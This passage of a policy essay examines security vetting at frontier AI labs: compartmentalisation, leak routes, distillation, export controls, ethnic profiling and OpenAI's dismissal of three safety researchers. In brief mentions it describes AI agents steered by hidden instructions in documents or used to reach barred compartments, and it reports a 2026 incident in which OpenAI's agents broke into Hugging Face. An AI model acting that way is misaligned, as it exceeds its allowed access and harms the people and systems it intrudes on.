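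Vetting may also deter people from trying to leak secrets. The National Academies accepted that polygraph tests can discourage misconduct and draw out confessions, even though it judged them too inaccurate for screening employees. An employee tempted to sell a secret may hesitate if someone reviews staff finances every few months. To plant an agent, a state intelligence service would have to find someone with a clean history and protect their cover for years. It could probably do so, but fewer agents would qualify. The size of this benefit is unknown because nobody can count the attempts that vetting deterred, but I expect it is larger for opportunists than for planted agents.

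### Fewer people in the know

Reducing the number of people who need vetting is a cheaper way to make it work, as the third row of the table suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their scheme because the most valuable methods are often so easy to share that guarding just a few of them may not be enough. The restrictions tighten at each step from level 2 to level 5, so that fewer people know a complete method and fewer devices hold it.

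As a rough illustration, if each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one of *n* people who know a secret is a spy is 1 − 0.999^*n*. Vetting that removes 80% of spies would cut each employee's chance of being a spy to 1 in 5,000.

| | 600 people know the method | 30 people know the method |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 45% | 3% |
| Vetting removes 80% of spies | 11% | 0.6% |

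On these assumptions, cutting the group from 600 to 30 reduces the risk of a leak more than vetting all 600, and doing both reduces it most. The calculation overstates the benefit of compartmentalisation because a spy would try to join the 30. It also assumes that the other 570 cannot work out the method from what they see, which is doubtful when the central idea takes ten minutes to explain.

Los Alamos shows why researchers resist such barriers. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss their work across the laboratory because he thought restricting discussion would delay the bomb. Stricter barriers would have kept some information from Fuchs, but he worked on the plutonium bomb's detonation and would have known a great deal under almost any arrangement.

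### Leaks that need no spy

A thief may not need an insider's help. The New York Times reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024) that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of staff discussions about its technology. Vetting the people in those discussions would not have kept the intruder out. Keeping sensitive methods off a widely shared system might have limited the damage.

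Researchers also carry knowledge to competitors lawfully. They may not take confidential files or disclose trade secrets to a new employer, but they still remember which approaches failed. After suing Li, xAI brought a separate case against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She also rejected an amended version and warned that xAI's approach could expose employers to liability whenever they asked candidates about past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

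Customers can extract some of a model's value through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities, but not its weights or training method. Defending against distillation means monitoring customers rather than staff.

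Rivals also make discoveries themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its training method. Knowing that the idea worked must have helped DeepSeek, but OpenAI had revealed that by releasing o1. If competitors can reproduce a major advance that quickly, even perfect vetting protects it for only about four months.

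AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could also leak a lab's secrets. An agent that writes code may be able to read much of what an engineer can, but it has no finances or foreign relatives to investigate. An attacker could try to steer it with instructions hidden in a document. An employee could also ask an agent with broad access to summarise work from a compartment the employee cannot enter. Labs therefore need to limit and log each agent's access, or they will undo the barriers they have built between people.

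### Aschenbrenner's deadline

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs toward artificial general intelligence to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless security became much better. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

None of the three court cases supports his forecast. Ding's thefts took place before he made it and mostly concerned the infrastructure for training models. Li allegedly took xAI's secrets to an American company, and the accusations against Alfozan involve Saudi Arabia. DeepSeek's progress doesn't prove the forecast right either, since a lab can catch up through its own research, published work or distillation.

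The lack of a public case is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a successful thief would try to keep the theft quiet. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 50% chance in 2024 and thought a successful theft had a 20% chance of becoming public by now. After seeing no such case, they should lower their estimate only to about 44% (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). The Harrises, who advise assuming that China already has the labs' secrets, would put the probability much higher. Aschenbrenner may have been right that a serious leak was likely, but the public evidence does not justify his certainty that one would happen, let alone that an insider would be responsible.

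## Objections about talent, openness and civil liberties

Vetting could harm American labs more than it helps them, even if it stops some leaks. Critics fear that it would drive away foreign researchers, cut labs off from outside scientists, and give employers too much power over their staff's private lives.

### The researchers a lab could lose

In July 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, Khawam and Schnabel report in Just Security. A nationality rule would exclude fewer people than that, because many immigrants have become citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that among authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference, 38% of those working at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.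 These figures are not specific to the staff of frontier labs, which do not publish such data.

Excluding people on this scale would have to prevent many leaks to be worthwhile. Suppose Chinese nationals do a fifth of a lab's research, and half of the lab's discoveries leak. If the lab excludes them and cannot replace them, it works at 80% of its former speed. To have as many exclusive discoveries as before, it must keep 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8) of its discoveries secret instead of 50%. Exclusion would therefore have to prevent a quarter of leaks from all sources, including hacking, careless talk and people of other nationalities.

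The excluded researchers may also go to work for the rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his US security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led ballistic missile development.

Established AI researchers have not left in large numbers so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still did. That is reassuring about people already settled in America, but the study did not cover students who decided not to come.

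### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any country, or to release them to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access. The settlement covered only those two models, so officials could still issue a similar order for another model or another lab.

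Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by The Information, a technology news site, that members of the administration had earlier suggested going further by barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order issued that June.

The export order, which was not a vetting scheme, applied equally to a long-serving engineer and an anonymous customer abroad, and an employee with a spotless record could do nothing to regain access. Vetting seems generous by comparison, and a lab that had already checked its foreign staff would have a better case for keeping them at work the next time officials became alarmed.

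Careful controls do not always save people's jobs, however. Toni Feder reported in the June 2025 issue of *Physics Today* that about 60 non-citizens, mostly from China, lost access to the campus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in February 2025. A new law had barred Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian scientists from such laboratories unless they had US resident status.

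Foreign scientists at these laboratories do unclassified work under extensive security rules. One Livermore physicist could use only specified computers even before the ban. The physicist can still run simulations from an off-site building, but some colleagues have lost the equipment they need for experiments. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told Feder that a laboratory has to attract the smartest people and then manage the risk. The law allows waivers, but Hecker does not expect the government to grant any.

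### Whether vetting by conduct works for Chinese nationals

Defenders of vetting reply that labs should judge people by their conduct and access to secrets rather than their nationality. This should work well for researchers from most countries, but it is harder to apply to Chinese nationals.

Khawam and Schnabel recommend a "substantive contacts" test whose criteria include continuing contact and regular travel. A Chinese researcher who phones home every week and visits every New Year would meet both. The test could therefore flag most of a lab's Chinese staff, even though it is meant to avoid singling people out by nationality.

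Gaps in people's disclosures are weak evidence that they are spies. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator, told Feder that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75–80% of those have failed to report something. Shannon thinks most of the omissions are paperwork errors and only 3–5% are deliberate. By his estimates, more than 700 of every 1,000 researchers would have failed to report something, perhaps 20 to 40 of them deliberately, and few of those would be spies. Shannon works for a company that sells research-security assessments, so his estimates may be high.

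A lab could look instead for unexplained money, deliberately hidden contacts and attempts to open files unrelated to a person's work. These are better evidence than having family in Shanghai, but they do not address the threat that worries the Harrises most, which is that the Chinese state will pressure someone through relatives. A person in that position may have done nothing wrong yet, so no check of past conduct will find the problem. The lab can only limit how much any one person could give away and make it safe for staff to report a threat.

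Export law adds an obstacle when the work involves controlled technology. Before licensing a Chinese employee, officials assess the person's résumé for the risk of diversion, and they can require safeguards at the lab as a condition of approval. Vetting by conduct can let Chinese nationals stay in most jobs at a frontier lab, but probably not in weapons testing, because the policy is to refuse licences for military data. They will also still face more suspicion than their colleagues.

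### Secrecy and outside research

AI advanced quickly while companies published their methods. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and its competitors built their own models on it. When labs keep such ideas secret, other researchers waste time rediscovering them, and outside safety researchers cannot check what a lab says about its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of such methods is "highly contested".

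Vetting would take few papers out of the public record, because frontier labs had largely stopped publishing before anyone proposed to vet their staff. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. Aschenbrenner also writes in Situational Awareness that academic research contributes surprisingly little to frontier progress.

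Vetting could seriously harm private exchanges between safety researchers. Many models write out their reasoning, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. A new model design might make that reasoning harder to read. The design would be an algorithmic secret that a rival would like to steal, but safety researchers elsewhere would also have good reason to know about it.

Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable when OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say such work "can only succeed through extensive communication with external parties".

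A lab can sometimes tell outsiders that a model's reasoning has become harder to read without explaining why. But that will not always be enough, and even a general description of a simple method may reveal too much. A lab could vet outsiders whose work requires closer access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that much access are insiders too, and a lab may be more willing to admit them if it can vet them first. Vetting could make labs more open in this way, provided they do not use it to choose only friendly evaluators.

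### What Andreessen concluded

Opponents of secrecy sometimes argue that labs have little left to protect. Marc Andreessen seems to support this argument, since he wrote in March 2024 that he assumed China was already getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research. Situational Awareness quotes the passage but omits his conclusion.

Andreessen was replying on X to the investor Vinod Khosla, who had compared AI to the atomic bomb project to argue against releasing models openly. Andreessen accepted the comparison for the sake of argument and listed the clearances, polygraph tests and armed guards it would require. He said OpenAI had nothing of the kind and concluded that the government must nationalise the company at once. He was almost certainly being ironic, since he is a prominent supporter of open-source AI and a critic of government control. His point was that people who compared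 AI to the bomb did not act as if they believed the comparison.

In the post, he did not argue that labs should publish their secrets because spies already have them. That would be a weak argument even if the labs were as compromised as he assumed. Publication would give the methods to every state and company, not just China, and a past theft does not expose future discoveries. The Harrises start from nearly the same assumption and recommend much tighter security.

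### Private lives and ethnic profiling

The stricter forms of vetting examine a person's debts, travel, family and friendships. Aschenbrenner would also restrict people's freedom to leave. If he means leaving the job, California law is an obstacle, because it voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain permits such agreements for limited periods. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff away from competitors for up to a year on full pay. Stopping researchers from leaving the country would be far harder to justify than a paid, temporary restriction of this kind.

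These burdens would probably fall most heavily on people of Chinese origin. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related crimes. Its successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, who received a 20-year prison sentence for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology.

Prosecutors also charged academics with concealing Chinese ties from the agencies that funded them, and several of these cases failed. They dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree on a verdict.

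MIT Technology Review reviewed the Justice Department's China Initiative in December 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. The conviction rate makes the initiative look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and many defendants were abroad.

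The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had driven any decision, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

The perception itself had consequences. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. But Feder found in 2025 that some faculty of Chinese origin had stopped seeking federal grants, and that one physics professor no longer worked with former students who had moved to China.

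Fear of this kind harms security as well as science. A researcher approached by a foreign agent is the best source of information about that agent, but is unlikely to report the contact if doing so could end their career.

### Appealing against a refusal

Someone who fails a government security check can challenge the result only in limited ways. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then removed him from his job, which required one. The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy by five votes to three, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal, only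 matters such as whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

Executive orders entitle applicants who are denied a clearance to written reasons, as far as national security permits, and to a chance to reply. A contractor's employee can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The executive branch still makes the final decision on whether to trust the person.

A lab employee could end up with less protection than Egan had. If the government sent the lab only a recommendation, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest, that would not be a clearance decision, so the employee might have no right to reasons or a hearing. The lab could not explain a refusal either, because it would not know the reasons.

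### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A company that monitors its staff for leaks can also use what it learns against critics. Three dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that news of the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang came out on 1 October. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to carry out an independent audit.

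OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company added that they had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It did not say publicly what the violations were.

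The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing but told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues explain that she had this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

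OpenAI reportedly also checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the Hugging Face incident with METR. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

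Disappearing messages fit either account, since a person might use them to hide a leak or to speak frankly about an employer. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the details of the alleged violations. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding those details, but its remaining staff cannot learn from the case what they may say to an outside evaluator. Aschenbrenner, who wants far stricter monitoring than this, gives a similar account of his own dismissal.

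In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to someone who takes concerns to METR or a newspaper.

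### Safeguards for vetted staff

A lab could meet many of these objections by limiting whom it vets and what it does with the results:

- It should reserve intrusive checks for the few posts with access to weights or a complete secret method. It would then raise fewer false alarms and could investigate each one properly.
- It should give written grounds for withdrawing access. When the evidence is secret, the employee should at least get a summary and be able to answer it.
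- Someone outside the employee's chain of command should hear appeals and see the whole file. Britain has a Security Vetting Appeals Panel for people who lose a government clearance, although it can only advise the department concerned.
- It should name the regulators and evaluators to whom staff may report safety concerns, and say what they may disclose. The vetting team should not pass information about those reports to managers.

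None of this would cost much compared with the vetting itself. The second safeguard is the hardest to provide, because a summary that protects an intelligence source may be too vague for an innocent person to rebut. A lab can soften the consequences by moving the person to less sensitive work at the same pay, which also makes it easier for the lab to act on a suspicion it cannot prove.
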